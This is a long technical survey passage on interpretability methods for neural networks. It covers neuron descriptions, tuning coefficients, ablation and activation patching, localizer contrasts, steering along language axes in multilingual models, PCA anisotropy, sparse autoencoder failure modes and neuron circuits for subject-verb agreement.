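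Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the arrangement of sentences in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction are likely to have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one collection can be about songs and those in another about historical events, even if the direction represents neither.

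These neurons were coordinates of BERT's output vector, which are not a strongly privileged basis, so they unsurprisingly did no better than random directions. MLP neurons might do better in the same comparison, but their top examples can also be misleading. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes an MLP neuron in Pythia-70m that responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 top examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so the top examples left out almost everything else that activated it.

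The strongest activations may also account for little of what a neuron contributes. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng ablated neurons one at a time and measured the change in the network's predictions for each image. On average, the 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top half accounted for 77%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, and methods that used only its top images missed the dogs.

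Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. The interpretation of the JavaScript neuron passed such a test, while that of neuron 221 failed one. Running the same procedure on random directions also gives a useful baseline. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Automated scores therefore need this comparison as much as human judgements do.

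### How well descriptions predict new text

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested some of GPT-4's best descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons on new sentences. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 (0.6% of the total) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each description, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that activated each neuron and checked whether those words fitted its description.

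On average, 64% of the words that fitted a neuron's description activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated it fitted the description. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron that was supposed to detect days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday" in the test sentences, and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 was not associated with a higher F1.

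The original score missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to "2000" but is described as responding to "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. The description could get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

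The new test counts any activation above zero as a response, so a description that correctly predicts all the strong activations would still lose points for missing weak ones. Even so, the missing responses to words like "Thursday" are real errors. When Huang and colleagues used a linear probe to combine the 16 neurons whose descriptions best matched a concept, F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 random neurons from one layer reached 0.69, so information about these concepts was available well beyond the neurons with matching descriptions.

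The evidence suggests that a single variable or short phrase predicts activity well for only a small minority of neurons. In GPT-2 XL, 0.6% of neurons passed the original threshold, and many of those descriptions failed on new sentences. The 7% of neurons in Pythia-160M that had a match in GPT-2 are the most promising candidates for simple descriptions, but nobody tested descriptions of all of them, and their share falls as models grow. For the remaining neurons, adding more concepts brings limited improvement. In ResNet-50, descriptions with up to ten concepts had an average correlation of 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variance.

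These figures may understate how well current methods work. GPT-4 wrote its descriptions in 2023, and OpenAI found that more capable models wrote better ones, although scores fell as the model under study got larger. A more capable model would not help, however, if a neuron responds to dozens of unrelated phrases, because no short description of it would be accurate.

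## Whether the model uses the neurons that tuning selects

A neuron can respond to a grammatical property in every test sentence without affecting the words the model produces, so only an intervention can show whether it affects them. Earlier researchers had ablated selected neurons to look for such effects. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared ways of selecting neurons, including one based on tuning, and tested which of the selected neurons the model used.

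They studied multilingual BERT, a text model trained on many languages, which gives each word a vector of 768 coordinates after every layer. They examined vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12 for 13 grammatical attributes, such as number, gender and tense, in nine languages. Not every language marks every attribute, so this gave 156 configurations of language, attribute and layer. The neurons in this study are the coordinates of a layer's output, which do not form a strongly privileged basis.

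### Three rankings of the same neurons

For each configuration, Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in three ways. The linear ranking orders neurons by the average absolute size of their weights in a trained linear probe. These are decoding weights, so a neuron can rank highly just because it helps the probe cancel noise. The Gaussian ranking assumes that each neuron's activity follows a bell-shaped distribution for each label. It starts with the neuron that best predicts the label, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the prediction.

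The third ranking, which they introduced, uses no probe. It gives each neuron the score

score = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is the neuron's average activity for words with label z, and the sum runs over all pairs of labels. With two labels, the score is the difference between two averages, which is the size of the neuron's tuning coefficient.

The mean-difference score doesn't account for how much a neuron's activity varies among words with the same label. For example, a neuron that averages 10 for one label and 12 for the other, with a standard deviation of 20 within each label, outranks one that averages 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, although the second neuron separates the labels far better. We should therefore expect this ranking to do poorly when it is judged by how well a probe can predict the label from the selected neurons.

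### Good probes and good rankings

Researchers usually tested a ranking by training a probe on its top k neurons and measuring the probe's accuracy. This accuracy also depends on the probe, which is the first pitfall that Antverg and Belinkov describe. They therefore tested both a linear and a Gaussian probe on seven orderings of the neurons: the three rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random order.

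In almost half of the configurations, the random order did worse than every ranking and better than every reversed ranking. In the rest, one probe could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own ranking. A researcher who tested each ranking only with its own probe would have attributed the probe's success to the ranking.

One reason for a probe's success is that it can memorise particular words. A control task measures how easily a probe can do this. It assigns a random label to each word, so that "dog" might always be A and "runs" always B, and trains the probe to predict these labels. Grammar cannot help with this task. The probe's selectivity is

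selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control task, and another scores 88% and 60%. The first probe's selectivity is 5 points and the second's is 28, so the second's result is better evidence that the neurons carry grammatical information. Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian probe was usually more accurate but less selective than the linear one.

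With the same probe, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking was best for large ones. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than both.

### Changing the selected neurons

The second pitfall is that a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons and let the remaining layers produce a word. They did this in English, Spanish and French. They didn't hide any words from the model, so without an intervention it only had to reproduce the word it had read.

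Surprisingly, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, usually left the output unchanged. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words or punctuation instead of the same word in another grammatical form. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons first sometimes gave better results than removing the highest-ranked ones first.

They then tried moving the neurons from one label towards another:

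n′ = n + α(q(z′) − q(z))

Here z is the word's current label, z′ is the intended one, and α falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. The intervention succeeds if it changes the attribute but keeps the base word, for example by turning "makes" into "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the values of the top 50 neurons in the mean-difference ranking succeeded for 37% of words and caused errors in 49% overall. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors in only 1% and never produced the intended change.

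In most configurations, the mean-difference ranking now changed the attribute more often than the probe-based rankings, and with fewer neurons. For Spanish number in layer 12, it reached 40% with 80 neurons, while the linear ranking reached 23% with 150 and the Gaussian ranking 16% with 140. Changing its neurons also caused more unrelated errors, so they seem to serve other purposes too.

This result supports using tuning coefficients to identify which neurons the model uses, but the test is biased in their favour. It shifts each neuron along the difference between its class averages, and shifts the highest-ranked neurons furthest, so ranking neurons by that difference produces the largest total change. It also shifts the highest-ranked neuron by eight times the gap between the averages, which may take it far outside its normal range. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking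 did about as well as the mean difference. For English tense in layer 7, the linear ranking succeeded on 34% of words, compared with 9% for the mean difference.

### Contrasts borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a localizer, a short experiment that compares activity in two conditions. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied one to language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. For each coordinate of each layer's output, they calculated

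t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(s₁²/m₁ + s₀²/m₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average sizes of its activity for sentences and non-words, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of sentences and strings. The numerator is a tuning coefficient for a variable that is 1 for sentences and 0 for non-words, and the denominator is its standard error. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates, the top 1% is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

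The researchers set the selected units to zero in ten models and tested them on three sets of language tasks. Zeroing 0.125% of the units, about 160 in a model of this size, greatly reduced performance, while zeroing the same number of random units had little effect. With 1% of the selected units zeroed, models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" instead produced strings like "foxfool foolfool".

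The same method worked much less well for reasoning and social understanding. Removing units that responded more to hard problems than to easy ones had a specific effect in only three of the ten models. Removing units selected using stories about other people's beliefs had a specific effect in four.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi et al., 2025) tested these two contrasts on 11 language models and five models that also process images. The social contrast compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about a photograph that no longer matched reality. The mathematical contrast compared hard and easy arithmetic. In separate tests, the researchers zeroed the top 1% of units, the least active 1%, and a random 1%.

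Removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop in performance than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units hurt performance significantly more than removing the top ones. Removing units from the mathematical contrast also hurt performance on all three social benchmarks more than removing units from the social contrast did. The tuning therefore poorly predicted which tasks depended on the units.

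*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) studied 20 models and reached a more positive conclusion, that reasoning about beliefs and interpreting what speakers mean depend on some of the same units. It used several social contrasts and compared the selected units with the least active ones. Its broader range of contrasts may explain part of the difference, since Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their own were too narrow. Ten stories per condition is also a small sample for choosing among hundreds of thousands of units.

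### Units for 67 grammatical patterns

Contrasts between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences give more consistent results. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, with each set testing one pattern of English grammar. They used half of each set to find the 1% of units with the highest t-values, then removed these units and checked how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the remaining pairs.

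The selection was reliable. When the researchers selected units using each half of a set separately, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, depending on the pattern. Two random selections of 1% of units would have an expected overlap of 1%.

Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. But the average drop varied by model, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Google's Gemma. Across the 67 patterns, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relation between how reliably they could select the units and how much zeroing them lowered accuracy. A stable tuning coefficient is therefore not evidence of a large effect on the output.

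The number of units and the replacement value also mattered:

| Units removed | Replacement value | Drop for selected units (points) | Drop for random units (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | Average activity | 7.88 | 5.82 |

When the researchers removed 5% of the units, most of the damage no longer depended on which units they chose. Replacing units with an average instead of zero also narrowed the gap from about 6 points to 2.

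### Does zero ablation cause the damage?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to conclusions drawn from setting units to zero. A unit's activity may never be near zero in normal use, so zeroing it can give later layers a vector unlike any they saw in training. Suppose a unit averages 9 for singular nouns and 11 for plural ones. Replacing its activity with the overall average of 10 moves it by about 1 and removes the information about number. Setting it to zero moves it by about 10, five times the gap between singular and plural, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with number.

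Hanna and colleagues also point out that a few outlier units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. Storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. They argue that the language localizer may have found such outliers instead of a language network.

A large activity alone does not give a unit a high t-value, because multiplying the activity by 20 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of t by 20. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also divided grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and repeated their selection on this contrast. The units selected from the two halves of the data overlapped by only 1.03%, so the method does not select the same outliers for every contrast.

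But an outlier can still respond reliably to a contrast, and a random control is unlikely to reveal the problem. If ten of a model's 131,072 units are outliers, a random 1% of units has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, while the selected set might contain all ten. The gibberish after ablation fits this explanation, since losing only grammar should leave some sensible words.

The syntax study's test using average activity is inconclusive. Kryvosheieva and colleagues gave every removed unit the same value, the average over all units in all layers. In most of the models this average was extremely close to zero, so the test was nearly the same as setting the units to zero. A better test would give each unit its own average, or a value it takes on a similar input.

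Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem had a slightly altered version with a different answer, such as "86 + 16" for "86 + 15". They replaced MLP neurons' activities on the original problem with those from the altered version, which keeps each value within the neuron's normal range.

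For each task, they selected the most important 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activity during every other task, and measured the loss of accuracy:

| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks of the same kind (points) | Drop on tasks of other kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

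Zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results. Comparing sets of neurons selected for different tasks is a stricter test than comparing with random neurons, because each set contains neurons that matter for some task. General damage from outliers would have lowered accuracy across tasks. Hanna and colleagues' objection therefore remains serious for the early localizer results, but it cannot explain every task-specific effect of ablation.

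### Tuning combined with influence

Han and colleagues did not select neurons by tuning alone. They scored each neuron with

score = (n_original − n_altered) · ∂L/∂n

where L is the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. The first factor measures how the neuron responds to the change in the problem, as a tuning coefficient does. The second estimates how much the answer responds to a small change in the neuron. A neuron that changes by 4 but has a gradient of 0 scores 0. One that changes by only 0.5 but has a gradient of 2 scores 1.

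The gradient matters in practice. Wu and colleagues compared two rankings of language neurons in an audit of 17 models. The rankings gave different results, which they attribute to neurons that are highly active in a language but have little influence on the model's predictions.

A similar method produced one of the largest reported effects on grammar. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They scored each MLP neuron by integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of the output as the activity rises from zero to its actual value a:

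score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here P is the probability of the predicted word class as a function of the neuron's activity, and P′ is its gradient. If only this neuron changes, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), which is the effect of setting the neuron to zero.

The researchers kept the neurons that scored highly most often for each of four word classes. They used a chi-squared test to discard those that appeared about equally often for all four, relative to how common each class was. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the class of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. The rate for the selected neurons ranged from 22.3% for nouns to 59.2% for adjectives.

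This shows that a small set of neurons can strongly influence which kind of word comes next, but it is weak evidence about tuning. The researchers selected the neurons partly by their estimated effect on the output, so we would expect them to have a larger effect than random neurons. They also disabled the neurons for all four classes together, so the result does not show that verb neurons matter more for verbs than for nouns. Many word classes would also have changed if disabling the neurons had simply made the model produce nonsense.

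### Chinese neurons that also serve Japanese

Work on language neurons shows how a causal test can fail because the label is too narrow. Earlier methods counted how often a neuron's activity was positive in each language and looked for neurons that were active mostly in one. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions of activity instead. For languages k and k′, the overlap is

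S(k, k′) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

where p_k(v) is the density of activity value v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values.

For each neuron, the method splits seven languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between any two languages in different groups is as small as possible. It keeps the neurons for which this overlap is especially small and labels each with the smaller group, which can be one language, such as French, or several, such as Chinese and Japanese.

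The researchers replaced each selected neuron's activity with its average in the other languages. On average, this changes the activity by the size of the neuron's tuning coefficient for the language label. For most languages in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the single-language neurons worsened predictions in that language and barely affected the others. But for Chinese, the prediction loss on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.01. With two earlier methods, the effects for Chinese were also weak, at 0.33 and 0.10.

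This was because 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese served several languages, and more than half belonged to the Chinese–Japanese group. Replacing the 232 neurons in that group raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. A researcher who looked only for neurons specific to Chinese could have concluded that the model had hardly any neurons that Chinese depended on. The two languages may share neurons because they share many written characters.

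This finding also makes other labels less certain. A "French" neuron in this study might serve Italian or Portuguese, which were not among the seven languages. A Chinese–Japanese neuron would look like a Chinese one in a test with only Chinese and English, such as the audit by Wu and colleagues.

Counting positive activity had also missed many English neurons, because between 63% and 72% of the single-language neurons for English had a negative average in English text. Negative averages are possible because the nonlinearity in these models lets small negative values through. A tuning coefficient would not miss these neurons for this reason, because it is based on the difference between two averages, and adding a constant to a neuron's activity does not change that difference.

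In a steering experiment, the researchers compared 68 English neurons with positive averages and 68 with negative ones. Steering with the negative neurons switched the output from English to another language in 76% of cases, compared with 15% for the positive neurons. For switching into English, the success rates were 43% with the negative neurons and 96% with the positive ones. Two neurons can therefore both distinguish English from other languages but influence the output differently.

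The study also has the best control for the size of the intervention. The researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by as many standard deviations as the selected ones. This raised the loss by only 0.013 in the target language and did the same damage in other languages, whereas moving the selected neurons raised the target language's loss by 1.198. The effect on a language therefore depended on which neurons they moved, not just on how far.

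### Redundant and shared neurons

Even a well-controlled ablation can miss a neuron that the model uses. Suppose two neurons are both 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the model outputs a plural verb whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Each has a tuning coefficient of 1. With a plural subject, setting either neuron to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the verb stays plural, but setting both to zero changes the verb. A score based on gradients would also miss both neurons, because a small change in either one does not take the sum across the threshold, which makes the gradient zero.

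*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports this kind of redundancy in a language model with specially designed MLP blocks. One easily interpretable unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing its contribution barely changed the next-token prediction (by less than 0.001 nats). Many other units carried the same feature, so the paper recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once. Redundancy in an ordinary model could likewise explain why Antverg and Belinkov saw no effect when they zeroed hundreds of coordinates.

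Conversely, ablating a neuron that serves several functions can have a large effect without showing what the neuron is for. In the syntax study, one Gemma unit was among the top 1% for 52 of the 67 grammatical patterns. Units for one kind of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, overlapped by 15% to 23% with units for other kinds, and by 13% with units that responded when the researchers replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one. Some "agreement units" may therefore respond to odd sentences in general.

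Finding neurons that a task needs is also easier than finding all the neurons it uses. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, small sets of connections that preserve at least 85% of a model's performance on a task when all other connections carry activity from an altered input. Across five models, circuits for different grammatical or lexical tasks shared only slightly more connections than circuits for unrelated tasks did. However, the grammatical and lexical circuits performed one another's tasks better than they performed tasks such as recalling facts. Two sets of components can thus perform similar tasks with little overlap, which would make a fixed list of "grammar neurons" incomplete. The circuits connect attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so they do not show which neurons within a block contribute.

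Ablation can provide evidence that the model uses a neuron, which a tuning coefficient cannot, but finding an effect is stronger evidence than finding none. If changing a neuron within its normal range impairs performance on one task, and equally large changes to other neurons do not, the model very probably uses that neuron for the task. If performance doesn't change, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other neurons may be carrying the same information.

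## Neurons, population directions and learned features as units of explanation

A tuning coefficient describes a single neuron, so it is most useful if neurons are the right units for describing the model's computation. Researchers can also push a layer's activity along a population axis, which changes many neurons at once, or change a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One way to compare these three units is to change each one and see what happens to the output.

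### Axes from averages and axes from variance

For a variable with two values, the simplest population axis is the difference of means:

v = h̄₁ − h̄₀

Here h̄₁ and h̄₀ are the average activation vectors of inputs with and without the property, so v is a list of tuning coefficients. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a common way to steer a model with such a vector.

PCA does not use labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards which component, if any, tracks the variable. One way is to calculate Cohen's d for each component. Cohen's d is the same measure of separation as d′ in the 17-model audit.

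The two methods can give quite different axes. Suppose two neurons vary independently within each language, with variances of 9 and 1, and both are 2 units more active in Chinese than in English. The difference of means is (2, 2). If half the sentences are in each language, the covariance matrix has rows (10, 1) and (1, 2). Its first principal component, (0.99, 0.12), mostly follows the more variable neuron and has a Cohen's d of only 0.75. The second, (−0.12, 0.99), has a d of 1.65, and the difference of means has a d of 1.26. The axis with the most variance is the worst of the three at separating the languages. Even the axis that separates them best may have no effect on which language the model writes.

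### Steering along a language axis

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. The calibration data were 10,000 to 20,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages. At each layer, Srivastav ran PCA on the residual-stream vectors at the ends of the sentences, kept 150 components, and chose the one with the largest Cohen's d. Steering then changed the activation to

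h′ = h + αΔa

where a is the chosen axis, scaled to length 1, Δ is the average gap between the languages along it, and α is the strength. With α = 1, the average English sentence moves as far along the axis as the average Chinese one.

In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese at layer 18 with α = 5 made 99% of the output's characters Chinese, while a random direction of the same length made only 3% Chinese. Steering from Chinese to English reduced Chinese characters to 0.1%, while the random direction left them at 87%. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the steering vector and not just its size. An α of 5 is large, at five times the usual gap, but smaller values sometimes worked too. At layer 20, α = 1 was enough to switch the output completely from Spanish to Chinese.

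Finding an axis in a layer did not mean that steering along it in that layer would work. Steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 of this 24-layer model and poorly in the early layers. The best layers also varied by model and language pair.

Srivastav also removed the axis:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · a)a

where μ is the average activation. This sets every sentence to the same position on the axis and leaves the other directions alone. In the early and middle layers, a model writing Chinese carried on almost as before, with about 89% Chinese characters. At the last layer, the share fell to 18%. Srivastav interprets this as the model falling back on English, and does not conclude that the model needs this one axis to represent language. Other directions may carry the same information.

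Steering can also damage other abilities. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time but lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from badly formatted answers, since 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. Strong steering produced no valid answers.

When Srivastav matched PCA and CAA directions by the size of the change they made, PCA switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and CAA in 11.2%. For Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. The comparison is fair but covers only one model and one pair of languages.

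### When the largest directions contain no language

PCA can mislead if a researcher keeps only the directions with the most variance. In many language models, activation vectors all point in similar directions and a few dimensions hold most of the variance, a property called anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examines how anisotropy affects four measures of whether models share representations across languages, using 21 models and ten languages.

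One measure keeps enough principal components to cover 98% of the variance and fits a separate bell-shaped distribution to each language. It then counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own, and a high count supposedly means that the languages share representations. In every model with a high count, just two components covered 98% of the variance at the layer where the count was highest.

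Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language from these two components and from the remaining dimensions. At the layers with high overlap scores, accuracy was at chance in the two-dimensional plane but reached 96% to 99% outside it. The high scores therefore came from a plane that already lacked language information. If ten languages overlap completely, about nine tokens in ten should fit some other language better than their own, which matches the score of 0.90 measured for Qwen3-8B.

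The measure also failed in the opposite direction. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model whose variance is spread over many dimensions, scored 0.03, the same as the mainly English OPT-6.7B. But when the researchers trained both models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM averaged 0.55 accuracy and OPT 0.41. Across all 21 models, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the PCA-based measure and 0.90 with a measure based on nearest neighbours in the full space.

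PCA can therefore miss a variable completely because it favours high-variance features, a bias that also appeared in small trained networks. Srivastav's method is less vulnerable to this because it searches 150 components and ranks them by how well they separate the languages. A difference of means keeps every dimension, but the researcher has to specify the variable first.

### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

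An SAE learns its directions from unlabelled activations. It assumes that each activation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, as in the superposition model. For an activation h, it first calculates one value for each entry in its dictionary:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

The weights U and thresholds b determine which entries are active. The SAE then rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

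ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one entry, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that encourages the SAE to use few entries of z. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest values of z.

In the earlier example with three features in two neurons, let the rows of U and the columns of D be the three feature directions, and let b and c be zero. The values in z are then the ReLU readouts from that example. When only one feature is active, the SAE reconstructs h exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the correct two entries of z are nonzero, but the reconstruction is only h/2.

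A researcher intervenes on a learned feature by changing its value in z and adding the resulting change in Dz to the activation. This moves the activation along a population axis, but the axis is learned during training, and researchers have to interpret it afterwards.

The main argument for SAEs is that a layer may have far more features than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give an example that favours learned features. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they looked for a unit that detects it. The text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons.

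The best neurons nevertheless distinguished text containing a phrase from text without it almost perfectly, averaging 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A neuron can therefore do very well on a probing test while responding most strongly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons' strongest activations were about as coherent as those of transcoder features. When they sampled from the whole range of activity, the neurons' scores fell further.

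### Splitting, absorption and unexplained error

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few dictionary entries, which can conflict with finding the model's own features. Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data that formed just two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. An SAE may therefore split one feature into many entries even if the data contain no finer features.

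In a related failure called absorption, a specific entry replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose the orthogonal unit vectors w₁ and w₂ are the directions for "starts with S" and the word "short". If each feature has its own entry, "short" activates both, and the penalty is 2. If the second entry instead points along (w₁ + w₂)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a penalty of 1.41. The entry for "starts with S" then does not activate on "short".

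Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found an entry for words beginning with S in the language model Gemma 2 2B that did not respond to "short". When they removed the entry for "short", the score of the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to other letters. Removing any other entry changed it by less than 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the S entry's strongest examples would miss this exception.

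SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. For Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fit by Engels and colleagues in which the unexplained share of variance is

0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

where N is the number of entries. With a million entries this gives 0.22, and if the fit holds for larger dictionaries, no number of entries would reduce it below 0.186. The missing part is not just noise, because a linear regression on the original activation can predict some of it. It also matters to the model, whose predictions get worse when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

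The size of an SAE's reconstruction error does not show how much of the computation is missing. Braun and colleagues found that one SAE used 593 dictionary entries around a single high-variance direction, although changing that direction barely affected the model's output after the first token. An SAE they trained to preserve the model's output used only two there.

### Dictionaries held near a random start

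Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE's success depends on the directions it learns. They trained ordinary SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Data, starting values and training settings were the same for all versions. The researchers' summary figures are close:

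| Test | Fully trained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions in predicting when an entry is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the single best entry in identifying a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit of 0.8 allows more learning than "near a random start" suggests. A direction can satisfy it by becoming 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any learned direction at right angles to r. The SAE can also learn when each entry should be active. Freezing the dictionary directions completely lowered the explained variance to 0.58 and gave an editing score of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. Learning the directions helps, but high scores on these tests are poor evidence that the learned directions are the model's own features.

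Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features even when superposition is present and the reconstruction looks good.

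### A neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement

Researchers had often dismissed neurons as units because earlier comparisons found that SAEs gave smaller circuits, which are sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues suspected that those comparisons had used coordinates of the MLP block's output when they should have used the activations just after its nonlinearity. They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs for choosing the units and 40 others for testing them.

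The measure of behaviour, m, is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. With every unit outside a circuit C set to its average activity, the researchers calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) comes from the whole model and m(∅) from the model with all the units averaged. To check whether C leaves anything out, they averaged the units in C and kept the others, called C̄:

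completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose m is 4.5 for the whole model, 0.5 with every unit replaced by its average, 4.3 with only the circuit working, and 0.7 with only the circuit's units replaced by their averages. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

Testing every possible set of neurons is impossible, so the researchers ranked them by attribution, an estimate of each neuron's effect on m. Their first method was integrated gradients. This time, they started each neuron at its activity n′ on the altered sentence, instead of at zero, and moved it to its activity n on the original sentence. This method gave the hundredfold difference in size between circuits of MLP neurons and circuits of MLP-output coordinates, but the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

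The second method, RelP, uses one gradient from a simplified copy of the model:

score = (n − n′) · ∂m_simplified/∂n

The simplified copy treats the attention weights, the scaling of each layer's input and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants for the current sentence. One multiplication remains in each MLP block, so RelP halves the gradients that pass through it. Without the halving, a product such as 2 × 3 = 6 would be counted twice, once for each factor. The researchers used the copy only to rank neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

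With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as an SAE feature circuit of the same size. A neuron counts twice if it appears at two word positions. Results in Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar, although those experiments used only integrated gradients.

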